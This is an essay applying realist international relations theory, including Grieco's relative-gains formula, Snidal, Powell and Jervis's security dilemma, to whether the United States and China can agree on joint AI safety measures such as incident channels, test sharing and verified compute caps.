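# Realism and great-power cooperation on AI safety

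## What realism claims and what counts as a joint AI safety measure

Realism is a family of theories of international relations. Realists hold that states put their own survival and relative power first, because no higher authority can protect them. This seems to imply that rival great powers, above all the United States and China, will refuse joint AI safety measures. A joint measure here is any step that two or more states take together to reduce the danger from AI.

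The events of September 2026 only partly fit that expectation. After a summit in Washington between President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping, both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later, Trump ruled out developing AI together with China. According to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*, he argued that this would amount to "giving away secrets", and said of the American lead, "I want to keep it that way". The channel shows that the two rivals do not refuse all cooperation, but if common danger is pushing them together, its effect has been limited.

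### The realist argument

The argument has five premises.

1. States live in anarchy: no authority above them can enforce their promises. The word does not mean disorder, and an anarchic system can stay calm for decades.
2. States must rely on self-help. A state under attack has nobody it can count on for rescue, so it looks after its own defence.
3. Survival comes first. A state may also want wealth or prestige, but it can pursue neither once it has lost its independence.
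4. Intentions are uncertain. No government can be sure that another will not use its strength against it, and a friendly government may turn hostile later.
5. Power is relative. A state's safety depends on its strength compared with that of its rivals, so a rival's gain can be its own loss.

People usually conclude from realism that rivals will not cooperate on anything that matters to their power, including AI. For example, the United States and China might consider agreeing not to train models above a certain size. No court could make either government keep the promise, and neither government could be sure what the other would do with a model trained in secret. If one cheated, the other might discover too late that it had become weaker. So each would decline, even though both would be safer with the limit.

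In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, reaches much the same conclusion from a slightly different list of assumptions. He treats self-help and the pursuit of relative power as results, and adds the assumptions that every state has some capacity to hurt others and that states think strategically about how to survive. He writes that his assumptions make states competitive only in combination. A neighbour's unknown intentions are frightening only if the neighbour could do damage, so the argument applies to AI to the extent that governments see AI as a source of military strength, or of something that converts into it. A government that saw AI mainly as a tool for tax administration would have little reason to fear a rival's progress.

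Kenneth Waltz, who with Mearsheimer is among the most influential realists, used fewer premises. Mearsheimer explains in a later essay, *Reckless States and Realism*, that Waltz assumed only that the international system is anarchic and that states want to survive. From this Waltz inferred that states will try to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals. Mearsheimer thinks states want as much power as they can get. Realists who share Waltz's view on this are called "defensive", and those who share Mearsheimer's are called "offensive".

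A new technology does not invalidate realism's premises just by being dangerous. Waltz argued in 2000 that nuclear weapons had decisively changed how some states provide for their security but had left the anarchic structure of world politics unchanged. The same is presumably true of AI, unless a system is so powerful that whoever controls it could govern everyone else.

The last step of the argument is weak. Even Mearsheimer, who is no optimist, writes that states cooperate frequently. He thinks cooperation is sometimes hard to achieve and always hard to sustain, because each side worries that the other will gain more from the deal or cheat on it. But how much they worry depends on the deal. The five premises give a government reason to be wary of its rival, but concluding that it will refuse to cooperate requires further facts about AI and the proposed measure.

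### Two other accounts

Institutionalism is the theory that rules, information and repeated dealings let self-interested states cooperate under anarchy. Keohane and Martin (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, agreed with realists that states are rational egoists, that no higher authority can enforce agreements, and that states cooperate only where they have significant common interests. But institutionalists argue that if two governments expect to deal with each other for years, and each can find out whether the other is complying, then cheating now puts later benefits at risk, so keeping the agreement can be in each government's own interest. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, had already objected that institutionalists misunderstand how anarchy affects states' willingness to cooperate. Mearsheimer complained that they mostly study trade and the environment, where a bad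 agreement rarely leads to invasion. AI is both a commercial and a military technology, so it is not obvious which theory fits it better.

Constructivists doubt that a state's interests are fixed. They hold that shared ideas and past conduct shape what states want, and even what anarchy means to them. Jenny, a doctoral student in international relations writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Alexander Wendt's version, in which states may regard one another as enemies, rivals or friends, and cooperation is easier in some of these cultures than in others. As an example of how interests change, she notes that the great powers of the nineteenth century often counted colonies as part of their national interest, which few states would do now. Grieco cites research, much of it on crises, which found that bureaucratic politics, small-group dynamics and individual psychology all undermine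 the picture of the state as a single rational actor. If that is right, two presidents with the same power behind them might sign different agreements, and Trump's remark about the American lead is evidence about his own thinking as well as America's position.

### What counts as cooperation

This report takes its definition of cooperation from Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). Governments cooperate when they adjust their behaviour to the actual or anticipated preferences of others through policy coordination, and each partner then regards the other's policy as helping it towards its own objectives. A government that would have done the same thing anyway has not adjusted its behaviour, so its action does not count as cooperation.

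Keohane uses the term "harmony" for situations in which the policies each government chooses in its own interest already suit the others. Suppose that American and Chinese regulators each forbid companies to release models that teach terrorists how to culture a pathogen. Each country benefits from the other's rule, but would have made its own rule regardless. A joint statement praising both rules would change neither country's policy. Keohane thought harmony was rare in world politics. He also thought that cooperation presupposes actual or potential conflict, because otherwise governments would have no need to adjust their policies, and he hoped this point would lead realists to take cooperation seriously.

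Coercion is harder to separate from cooperation. Keohane counts threats and punishments among the means by which governments bring about cooperation, and he allows that very unequal powers can cooperate, so pressure alone does not show that an agreement is coercive. Mearsheimer quotes a more useful definition of cooperation from the political scientist Helen Milner, under which the adjustments are mutual and leave all sides better off than they would otherwise be. Suppose Washington cut off China's supply of an essential chip until Beijing closed a laboratory, and offered only to restore the supply. This would be coercion, because only Beijing would have changed its policy for good, and it would be worse off than before the threat. If the same threat led both governments to close comparable laboratories, and both preferred the result to the situation before the threat, it would have ended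 in cooperation.

### Four levels of joint measure

"AI safety cooperation" can mean anything from a telephone line to an inspector in a data centre. The measures fall roughly into four levels, according to how much a state gives up in power (its strength relative to the rival), information (what the rival learns) and freedom of action (what the state can no longer do freely).

Of the joint measures, talks and incident channels require governments to give up the least. The September fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes one of each: a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of Super Intelligence (SI), the Trump administration's new name for AI, and a bilateral channel for SI incidents. Neither takes away much power or freedom of action, but a government may have to share information. If it reports that its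 operators have lost control of a system, it admits a failure and shows its rival something about what the system can do. It can always choose not to report. A channel that carries only what both sides would have published anyway is a case of harmony rather than cooperation.

Governments could also exchange testing methods. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or deceiving the people who supervise the model, and governments could trade these tests or the procedures for running them. Here too, the sender mainly gives up information, and it is hard to limit how much. A good test shows the recipient which abilities the sender has learned to look for, and a technique for drawing a hidden ability out of a model may also help someone who wants that ability. The sender loses power only if this knowledge helps its rival catch up, and it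 loses hardly any freedom of action. Trump worried that in a joint venture China would "immediately gain access to things that we know that they don't know". He was talking about shared development, which would transfer far more than a set of tests, but sharing tests raises the same concern. How serious it is depends on how cleanly engineers can separate finding a danger from building a more capable system.

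In pledges about use, governments promise to limit what they do with AI but not what they build. They might promise, for instance, that a human will make every decision to launch certain weapons. If nobody checks compliance, the pledge requires them to reveal almost no information. Keeping it limits a state's freedom of action in a war or crisis, when a machine might have reacted faster, and the state could lose power if only one side has kept its word. Because a state that intends to break an unchecked pledge gives up nothing by signing, a signature alone is rather weak evidence that either government has adjusted its policy.

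Verified limits on development have serious drawbacks in every respect. One example is a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, with inspectors or instruments in data centres to check compliance. The leading state gives up the chance to extend its lead, and the trailing state may give up the chance to close the gap. Inspectors learn where the chips are and perhaps what they are running. Neither state can respond freely if a third country races ahead. Each also risks breakout, in which the other side leaves the agreement or secretly violates it to gain a lead before anyone can respond.

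The ranking is rough, because an unverified pledge about weapons reveals less than an exchange of tests does but could hurt a state far more in a war.

### Three predictions that go by one name

Someone who says realism predicts that cooperation on AI safety will fail may mean any of three predictions, and the same event can refute one without refuting the others.

One reading of realism is that rivals turn down every joint measure. This reading is the easiest to test, and the incident channel is already evidence against it. Its defenders could answer that the channel exists only on paper, and nobody outside the two governments can rule that out until there is an incident to report. But it is a poor reading of realism in any case, because Mearsheimer himself points out that rivals cooperate, citing Germany and the Soviet Union joining against Poland in 1939.

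A more plausible prediction is that rivals accept measures that require little sacrifice and refuse those that require a lot. In support, Open University's *China and the USA* quotes Waltz as arguing that even large absolute gains for both sides (gains compared with having no agreement) will not bring states to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities. The magazine India's World paraphrases a similar recent view from Mearsheimer, that China and the United States are developing competing orders while states retain narrower areas of cooperation. The prediction fits September 2026 very well. It may fit too easily, because it is impossible to refute unless we judge how much sacrifice a measure requires before looking at whether governments refused it. If a checked limit on development requires a lot of sacrifice by the account above, then a working one between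 Washington and Beijing would be a real failure for this version of realism.

The remaining version of realism holds that rivals agree only on balanced terms. Mearsheimer wrote in 1994 that rivals can strike deals that "roughly reflect the distribution of power" and that satisfy their concerns about cheating. His example was the arms control agreements of the Cold War, which dealt with the superpowers' own weapons. On this reading, even a verified limit on AI is possible, and it would count against realism only if its terms were unbalanced.

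Such terms may be hard to find. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead that Trump describes, and Beijing would have good reason to object. A common ceiling above what either side has now would let China catch up, and Washington would object. If the two governments also disagree about how far ahead the United States is, there may be no terms that both regard as balanced. An outside observer then couldn't tell whether they refused because the terms seemed unbalanced or because they would refuse any sacrifice. To tell the two predictions apart, one would need to see how a government responds to a measure that requires sacrifice, is balanced and can be checked.

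## Relative gains: refusing a deal because the rival gains more

A state's relative gain from an agreement is what it receives compared with what its rival receives. Many realists think a government may turn down an agreement that would benefit it if the agreement would benefit its rival more. If they are right, anyone arguing that the United States and China would agree to an AI safety measure would have to show that it would benefit both, and also that it would benefit them about equally or that neither would mind the difference.

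Waltz gave the classic statement of this problem in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wrote that when insecure states can cooperate for mutual gain, they have to ask "Who will gain more?" rather than "Will both of us gain?" If they divide the gain two to one, the state with the larger share may use its surplus to try to damage or destroy the other. This matters even if neither government is hostile now, since either may become so later.

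### Grieco's formula

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco turned Waltz's remark into a rule, which Lieshout (1992) quotes at length in *Neo-institutional realism*. The rule is that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. Grieco called such states "defensive positionalists", which care about their position mainly because they fear falling behind. He contrasted this with the political scientist Oran Young's reading of realism, in which every state wants the highest rank it can get. Grieco allowed that some states may be like that, but he thought all states fear the gains of others.

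He also put the idea into a formula. In simpler notation than his, it is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff from the deal, W is its partner's payoff, and U is how much the state values the deal overall. The coefficient k measures its sensitivity to the gap between the two payoffs. A state with k at zero looks only at its own payoff.

Grieco held that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, is above zero even between allies, and he had some evidence. Norway and Sweden are a standard example of neighbours that are confident they will not fight each other. Yet Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation during the 1950s and much of the 1960s, and dropped its opposition as it worried less about getting a satisfactory share of the gains.

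Suppose a deal is worth 5 to state A and 15 to state B, and k is 2 for both. A's utility is 5 − 2 × (15 − 5) = −15. Having no deal is worth 0, so A refuses, although it would have gained 5. If the same total of 20 is split so that A gets 9 and B gets 11, A's utility is 9 − 2 × (11 − 9) = 5, and A accepts. B accepts too, since its utility is 11 − 2 × (9 − 11) = 15.

When W is smaller than V, the gap adds to the state's utility, which fits badly with the idea of a defensive positionalist. With k at 2, A would rather take 6 while B gets nothing (utility 18) than have both sides get 10 (utility 10). A state that chose this way would be enjoying its lead, which Grieco thought only some states do. Counting only gaps in the rival's favour would fix this without changing A's choices in the two examples, though it would make more difference for a state that is already ahead.

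### Balance and refusal

In the example, A objects to its share and would sign the deal if the gains were divided differently. More generally, if the two sides can divide a total gain however they like, A accepts any division that gives it more than k/(1 + 2k) of the total.

| A's sensitivity k | A needs more than this share | Out of a total of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5 |
| 2 | 40% | 8 |
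| 10 | 47.6% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 49.75% | 9.95 |

The threshold stays below half however large k becomes. The same is true for B, so both sides would accept an equal split no matter how much they feared each other. A larger k mainly narrows the range of splits that both would accept. With k at 2 on both sides, A can end up with anything between 8 and 12. With k at 100, the range is 9.95 to 10.05. So if both sides can measure the gain and divide it, Grieco's theory predicts that they will bargain hard over the balance of gains and refuse the deal only if the bargaining fails.

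I doubt Grieco would have minded this conclusion.

Grieco's 1990 book, quoted in Milner's *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations* (1992), traced the collapse of international arrangements to the lack of "a balanced sharing among partners of the gains and costs". His 1988 article gives the example of European plans for an Economic and Monetary Union, which broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden while West Germany took too much of the gain. Governments designed its successor, the European Monetary System, to share gains and losses more evenly, and Italy and Ireland received special subsidies for joining. In another of the article's examples, Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a Nordic development bank, partly to bring Norway into a proposed economic union. Game theorists call such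 transfers side-payments. If A would refuse a deal that gives it 5 and B 15, B could get A to accept by paying it 4.

These were all friendly states, and a rival may be harder to compensate. But rivals often bargain over shares too. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that any good worth fighting over is divisible, and that a better share for one side always means a worse one for the other. His example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed after 1962. India signed even though it got less than it wanted. Miller treats the goodwill that followed as a benefit separate from the division. His account fits borders better than safety measures, because preventing an accident can help both sides without either taking anything from the other.

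The bargaining can still fail, most obviously when k is large and the gains are hard to measure. Suppose A and B split a gain equally, but each mistakenly believes it is getting only 49%. Both accept if k is 2 but refuse if k is 100. Bargaining can also fail when a safety measure comes in only two or three versions, none of them balanced, and the side that gains more has nothing to offer that the other wants.

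Rivals may also disagree about what counts as a balanced deal. Grieco's formula compares the sizes of the two gains, whereas according to the Open University, states that care only about relative capabilities agree only to changes that preserve their relative position. These standards can conflict. If A starts with a strength of 100 and B with 50, a gain of 10 each looks equal, but it cuts A's advantage from 2:1 to about 1.8:1. To keep the old ratio, A would need 13.3 of the combined gain of 20. If B uses Grieco's formula with k at 2, it needs more than 8. Their demands add up to more than 20, so they reach no deal, even though each asks only for what it considers a fair share. Milner calls decision-makers' perceptions of balance important and understudied.

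### Lieshout's objections

Lieshout accepts the basic tenets of realism but thinks Grieco is too pessimistic about cooperation. He points out that Grieco's formula gives a different answer from his verbal rule, which is that a state refuses a deal if its partner gains more. Suppose a deal is worth 25 to a state and 60 to its partner. Under the rule, the state refuses. But if k, the weight it gives to the gap in gains, is 0.7, its utility under the formula is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. Grieco meant k to make cooperation harder, but here the formula makes it easier than the rule does. The same happens whenever the gap is small, unless k is very large.

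The verbal rule and the formula are inconsistent, and the rule seems to be the one that needs correcting. Under the rule, a state gives up a gain of a million if its partner would get a million and one. Under the formula, a state weighs its own gain against the gap, which is closer to how one would expect a government to behave. The two are equivalent only as k grows without limit, when even the smallest gap outweighs any gain. Anyone who uses the verbal rule to predict that Washington or Beijing will refuse a measure is therefore assuming an enormous k and needs to justify it.

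Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores how bad it would be to have no deal. A state may hate that its ally will gain far more from an alliance and still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. Conversely, a state that would gain more than its partner has no reason to sign if it prefers things as they are.

The formula can account for this if we calculate the utility of having no deal instead of setting it at zero. A values the 5/15 deal at −15. If B is growing quickly and would gain 12 without the deal while A gained nothing, A's utility without the deal would be 0 − 2 × 12 = −24, so A signs. A still dislikes the gap of 10, but without the deal the gap would be 12. A danger that threatens both sides can have a similar effect, by lowering the value of having no deal.

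### Two states or many

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) found that if states do seek relative gains, the effect between two states is strong. This gives theorists a good reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

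The effect of caring about relative gains depends on the initial payoffs, as an invented example suggests. Suppose two states get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state that cares only about its own payoff will cooperate if it expects the other to, because 4 is more than 3. If it also gives the gap between their payoffs a weight of k, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3 + 3k, which exceeds 4 when k is above one third. A mild concern for relative gains therefore doesn't change the state's choice, but a stronger one turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If defecting had given the higher payoff from the start, any concern for the gap would have increased the incentive to defect.

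Snidal's best-known result is that the effect weakens quickly when there are more than two competitors. Suppose a third state, C, takes no part in the 5/15 deal, and A cares equally about its gap with each of the others. The deal puts A 10 behind B but 5 ahead of C, an average gap of 2.5. A's utility is 5 − 2 × 2.5 = 0, so it is indifferent to the deal. With a fourth state that also stays out, the average gap is zero, A's utility is 5, and it accepts. If a state refuses every unequal deal, the others may make those deals without it.

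The result is weaker if A places no value on being ahead of the outsiders, because it then accepts only when there are at least six states. If B accounts for a fraction w of A's concern and the outsiders for the rest, A's utility is 15 − 30w, so A refuses whenever B accounts for more than half. Even in a world of 190 states, the two strongest can therefore act as if they were the only two, if each worries mostly about the other. Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central.

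### Where the concern comes from

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected that both sides of the debate explained different behaviour by assuming different preferences: institutionalists assumed that states want absolute gains, and realists that they want relative ones. Miller explains the objection with a comparison from economics. An economist assumes that a firm wants profit whether it has a hundred competitors or none, and explains differences in its behaviour by differences in the market. Powell did the same for states. In his account, even a state that cares only about its own gains worries about a rival's larger gain when the rival might turn that gain into force against it.

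This could produce the same refusal as Grieco's formula. Suppose A cares only about its own payoff, and the deal again gives A 5 and B 15. If the extra 10 gives B a 20% chance of successfully attacking A, and such an attack would reduce A's payoff by 100, the deal is worth 5 − 0.2 × 100 = −15 to A, as before. If better defences cut the chance of a successful attack to 2%, the deal is worth 3, and A accepts it even though its preferences haven't changed.

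Powell suggested in a later review, *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994), that Grieco's formula might work as a "reduced form", a shorthand for a fuller model that explains where the concern for the gap comes from. But Grieco seemed to think that every state's utility must contain a separate term for relative gains, and Powell replied that this may be true of one model without being true of all. If k is a fixed feature of states, diplomats can only try to balance the gains, but if it reflects the chance of attack, they can also try to reduce it by making attack harder.

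In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco answered both critics. He charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid confronting the realist case. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof that relative-gains concerns weaken as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions that worried Grieco. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. One can imagine, for instance, that a state that gains more might use its new wealth to dictate terms of trade or win over its rival's allies, without any threat of war. Powell replied by discussing the value of alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints.

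Snidal seems to have the stronger argument about the number of states, provided that states spread their concern over several rivals. Grieco's point about other sources of sensitivity looks sound, but it fits into Powell's approach fairly easily. Economic pressure can be included among the things a rival might do with its gain, and k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, will still depend on circumstances.

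### What this means for AI

One has to estimate the value of k between Washington and Beijing from their circumstances, because it cannot be observed directly and inferring it from the deals they refuse would be circular.

On Powell's account, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, k, depends mainly on how easily a lead in AI can be turned into military force. A government will have a very high k if it believes that a slightly better system would let its rival disable its defences in an afternoon. Institutionalists often rely on the prospect of repeated dealings, but Miller points out that a game in which one player can eliminate the other has no second round. If AI instead raises productivity gradually, a rival's extra gain will take years to become military strength, which leaves time to respond. Nuclear weapons also lower k as long as each side could retaliate after an attack, so an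 AI system that could reliably find the other side's missile submarines would raise it again.

Lieshout adds that k depends on how close the rivals are in power. If one state is far stronger, it has little to fear from the other's gains, and the weaker one is reluctant to provoke it. As they approach parity, even a small increase in one side's strength looks like a threat to the other, especially when the future is hard to predict. The Open University notes that many realists expect states to care most about relative gains when facing a powerful and antagonistic rival. This suggests that k is fairly high between the United States and China, but gives no reason to think that they would accept only exactly equal gains.

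Whether the contest between the United States and China counts as a two-state case depends on how much each government worries about the other compared with other countries. If American officials worry about China far more than about all other countries' AI programmes combined, the two-state result applies, however many countries have programmes.

Third countries may not make cooperation on AI limits easier. In the example with A, B and C, the presence of C made the deal more attractive because A and B both pulled ahead of it. If the United States and China both slow AI development, however, countries outside the agreement can catch up. A government that cares about those gaps will like the limit less unless the other countries join.

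The joint measures also differ in how much power they shift. If both countries avoid an accident, neither can use its safety to attack the other, so on Powell's reasoning k should apply only to the part of the gain that a state could use against its rival. An incident channel might be worth 1 to each side in safety and shift no power at all. Its value is 1 whether k is 2 or 100, so even a very fearful government would sign. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 is therefore consistent with Grieco's theory, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the size of k.

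If two states exchange testing methods, the one that is behind will probably learn more about building capable systems. Pledges about how AI is used differ in how evenly they limit the two sides. A promise that humans will make every decision to launch nuclear weapons limits both about equally, while a promise not to use AI in cyberattacks is a bigger sacrifice for whichever side is better at them.

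Verified limits on development can shift a lot of power, so k, the weight a state gives to its rival's relative gain, matters most there. For example, a ceiling on training might be worth 10 to each side in safety but move the balance of power by 6 in China's favour. If k is 1, Washington values the ceiling at 10 − 6 = 4 and accepts. If k is 2, it values the ceiling at 10 − 12 = −2 and refuses. It might still accept a lower ceiling that moved the balance by only 4, or the original one if Beijing gave up something of similar military value, such as a class of missiles.

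A leading state may also refuse a deal because it wants its lead to grow. Suppose Washington expects to gain 6 from AI without a deal while Beijing gains 2, and a deal would give each of them 10. If Washington only fears falling behind, it compares 6 with 10 and signs. If it also values a growing lead, with k at 2, it values no deal at 6 + 2 × 4 = 14 and the deal at 10, so it refuses an equal deal that would have raised its own gain. Trump's wish to keep the American lead fits either attitude, because equal gains would leave the lead at its present size.

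Grieco wanted to test realism on economic relations among advanced industrial states, where it was least likely to succeed, and he suggested that institutionalists who wanted an equally hard test should look at military dealings between East and West. By that standard, limits on AI between the United States and China are an easy test for realism. A refusal would add little support for the theory, but a government that knowingly accepted a limit giving its rival the larger gain in power would be strong evidence against Grieco's rule.

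## Distrust: uncertain intentions, cheating and the security dilemma

Two governments can know that they would gain equally from an AI safety agreement and still not sign it, because each doubts that the other will comply. This problem is distinct from concern about relative gains, since it would arise even between states that cared only about their own payoffs.

People use the word "distrust" for three different doubts. Suppose the United States and China are considering a cap on the size of training runs. American officials might suspect that Beijing already wants to dominate Asia and would use a secret lead to do it. They might accept that Beijing only wants to be secure today but be unsure what it will want in ten years, under another leader. Or they might fear that a Chinese laboratory will cheat by training above the cap, whatever China's larger aims are.

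A state can raise one of these doubts without raising the others. A government with modest aims may cheat because it fears the other side is cheating, while a hostile one may keep an agreement for years if it expects its rival to detect any violation. Inspectors can reduce the fear of cheating, but counting chips reveals little about what a government wants and nothing about what its successors will want. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) thought inspection could make cooperation much easier, but conceded that even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other side will not develop aggressive aims later.

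### How much trust restraint needs

Jervis starts from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one of them chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may still chase the rabbit because he expects someone else to. The other man might not understand the situation, might lack self-control, or might think a third hunter is unreliable. Voicing this suspicion makes the problem worse, since everyone who hears it has a new reason to leave.

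Games of this kind are trust dilemmas, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. The invented game in the discussion of Snidal was one. Here are its payoffs again for one of the two states, whose payoffs are identical. "Restrain" means keeping to the cap and "race" means ignoring it.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

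Moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint raises each side's payoff from 2 to 4, so neither can object that the other gains more. But the choice also depends on p, the chance that the rival restrains itself. The expected payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would much prefer mutual restraint.

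Two peaceful governments can fall short of this threshold even if each is fairly confident that the other is peaceful. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B has the payoffs in the table and a 20% chance that B wants domination and will race regardless. That would be enough for A to restrain if a peaceful B were certain to restrain, but A knows that B has doubts about A too. If A thinks a peaceful B would restrain despite those doubts only 80% of the time, the chance that B restrains is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is below the threshold, so A races.

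The worse it is to be the only one to restrain, the higher the threshold. If that outcome is worth −6 instead of 0, restraint is worth 10p − 6, which reaches 2 + p only when p is at least 8/9. Jervis thought fear of exploitation drives the problem more than anything else, and one of his examples is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Two American officials with identical views of China's intentions could disagree about an AI cap in the same way, because one who thinks a Chinese lead would be a nuisance needs much less trust to support a cap than one who thinks it would be decisive.

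If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for any possible p. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and no level of trust makes restraint the better choice in a single play, though repeated play can change that. If Trump's wish to keep the American lead means that he prefers winning the race to mutual restraint, Beijing cannot change his choice by proving that it is sincere.

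Officials can also enter a race because they overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared the outcomes if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would.

### Offensive and defensive realism

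Defensive and offensive realists disagree about when states unsure of each other's intentions stop seeking power. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest of Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, describes defensive realists as "satisficers", who expect states to stop once they feel reasonably secure. It describes offensive realists as maximisers, who expect states to continue until they dominate their political environment.

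In Mearsheimer's version, even states that are not greedy can seek dominance. In a 2012 profile from the Washington think tank CNAS, he plays the part of China in front of a graduate seminar. He explains that China cannot trust the United States because states can never be certain about one another's intentions. China therefore wants to dominate Asia, he says, as the Americans have dominated the Western Hemisphere, in order to survive. If he is right, a peaceful China and an aggressive one would behave in much the same way, and American officials would learn little by working out which they faced.

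Charles Glaser, himself a defensive realist, notes in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003) that offensive realists recommend slowing China's economic growth and keeping its conventional and nuclear forces inferior. Defensive realists favour more cautious policies, including restraint in deploying missile defences. An offensive realist advising Washington would presumably want to hold back Chinese AI development, and would accept a cap only if it preserved or widened the American lead.

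The claim that states can never be certain of each other's intentions is a weak premise for such strong advice. Certainty would mean that p equals 1, but in the game above a state needs only 2/3. The threshold would reach 99% only if restraining alone were worth −97. *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) similarly argues that the assumption of uncertain intentions is either untenable or too weak to support Mearsheimer's conclusions, depending on how one reads it. Mearsheimer could fairly answer that he never relied on uncertainty alone, and that −97 is not an absurd value for being conquered. But then his advice depends heavily on how easily one state can conquer another, which defensive realists think varies.

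### Jervis's two variables

The security dilemma is the situation in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do this could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, the British believed it was aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but they often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

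This blindness makes distrust worse. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured the Senate that only a country planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. Anyone who believed this would have taken a Soviet objection as proof that the Soviets were planning aggression. But governments can also make the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s thought that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and Jervis blames the resulting policy for helping to destroy Europe. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, but that policymakers facing an insecure state have to consider the security dilemma.

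Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divides this balance into two questions. One is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and the answer mostly affects arms races. The other is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given existing forces, and the answer mostly affects crises.

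The other variable is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade another country, but tanks can be used either to invade or to stop an invasion. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the interwar disarmament talks, thought the distinction hopeless because a weapon looks offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis agrees that many cases are unclear, but he thinks some are clear enough to matter. For example, land-based nuclear missiles can be used to destroy the other side's missiles. Submarine-based missiles are poor weapons against other submarines, so each side can build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

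The two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell offensive from defensive arms | Peaceful states have to arm, and sometimes attack, like aggressors | The dilemma is milder, and peaceful states can often all be secure |
| Observers can tell them apart | Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states are safe, and aggressors give themselves away |

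Jervis places most of history in the top right. Europe before 1914 looked more like the top left, because its leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. So a mistaken belief that attack has the advantage can do as much harm as a balance that really does favour attack. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe note in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that governments have often overestimated attack. Their examples include Japan's invasion of China in 1937 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, both of which planners expected to be swift.

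Not every realist accepts this framework. In *Realists as Idealists*, a critique of Glaser's work, Mearsheimer (2011) writes that he does not find the offence-defence balance a useful concept, though he does not argue the point there. The concept is certainly hard to define. Bressler and colleagues list several rival definitions, including the ease of conquest, the character of the weapons and the relative cost of attacking, and a government could reach different conclusions depending on which one it used.

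### Where AI falls

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. From outside, a large training run looks much the same whether the government behind it wants to design drugs, find flaws in its own software or attack another country's, and the finished model may be able to do all three. Military experts at an interwar disarmament conference classed weapons as purely defensive if they could not move under their own power, or could move only after a long delay. Software can be moved quickly, so it does not fit that description.

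Some AI safety work, however, protects people without threatening anyone. One example is a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen. Much testing is also defensive, except for techniques that also help draw out dangerous abilities. Safety work is therefore among the more defensive parts of AI, which should make it easier to share. A cap on training is harder to agree on because it restricts general capability, and a government cannot give up a model's offensive uses while keeping the others.

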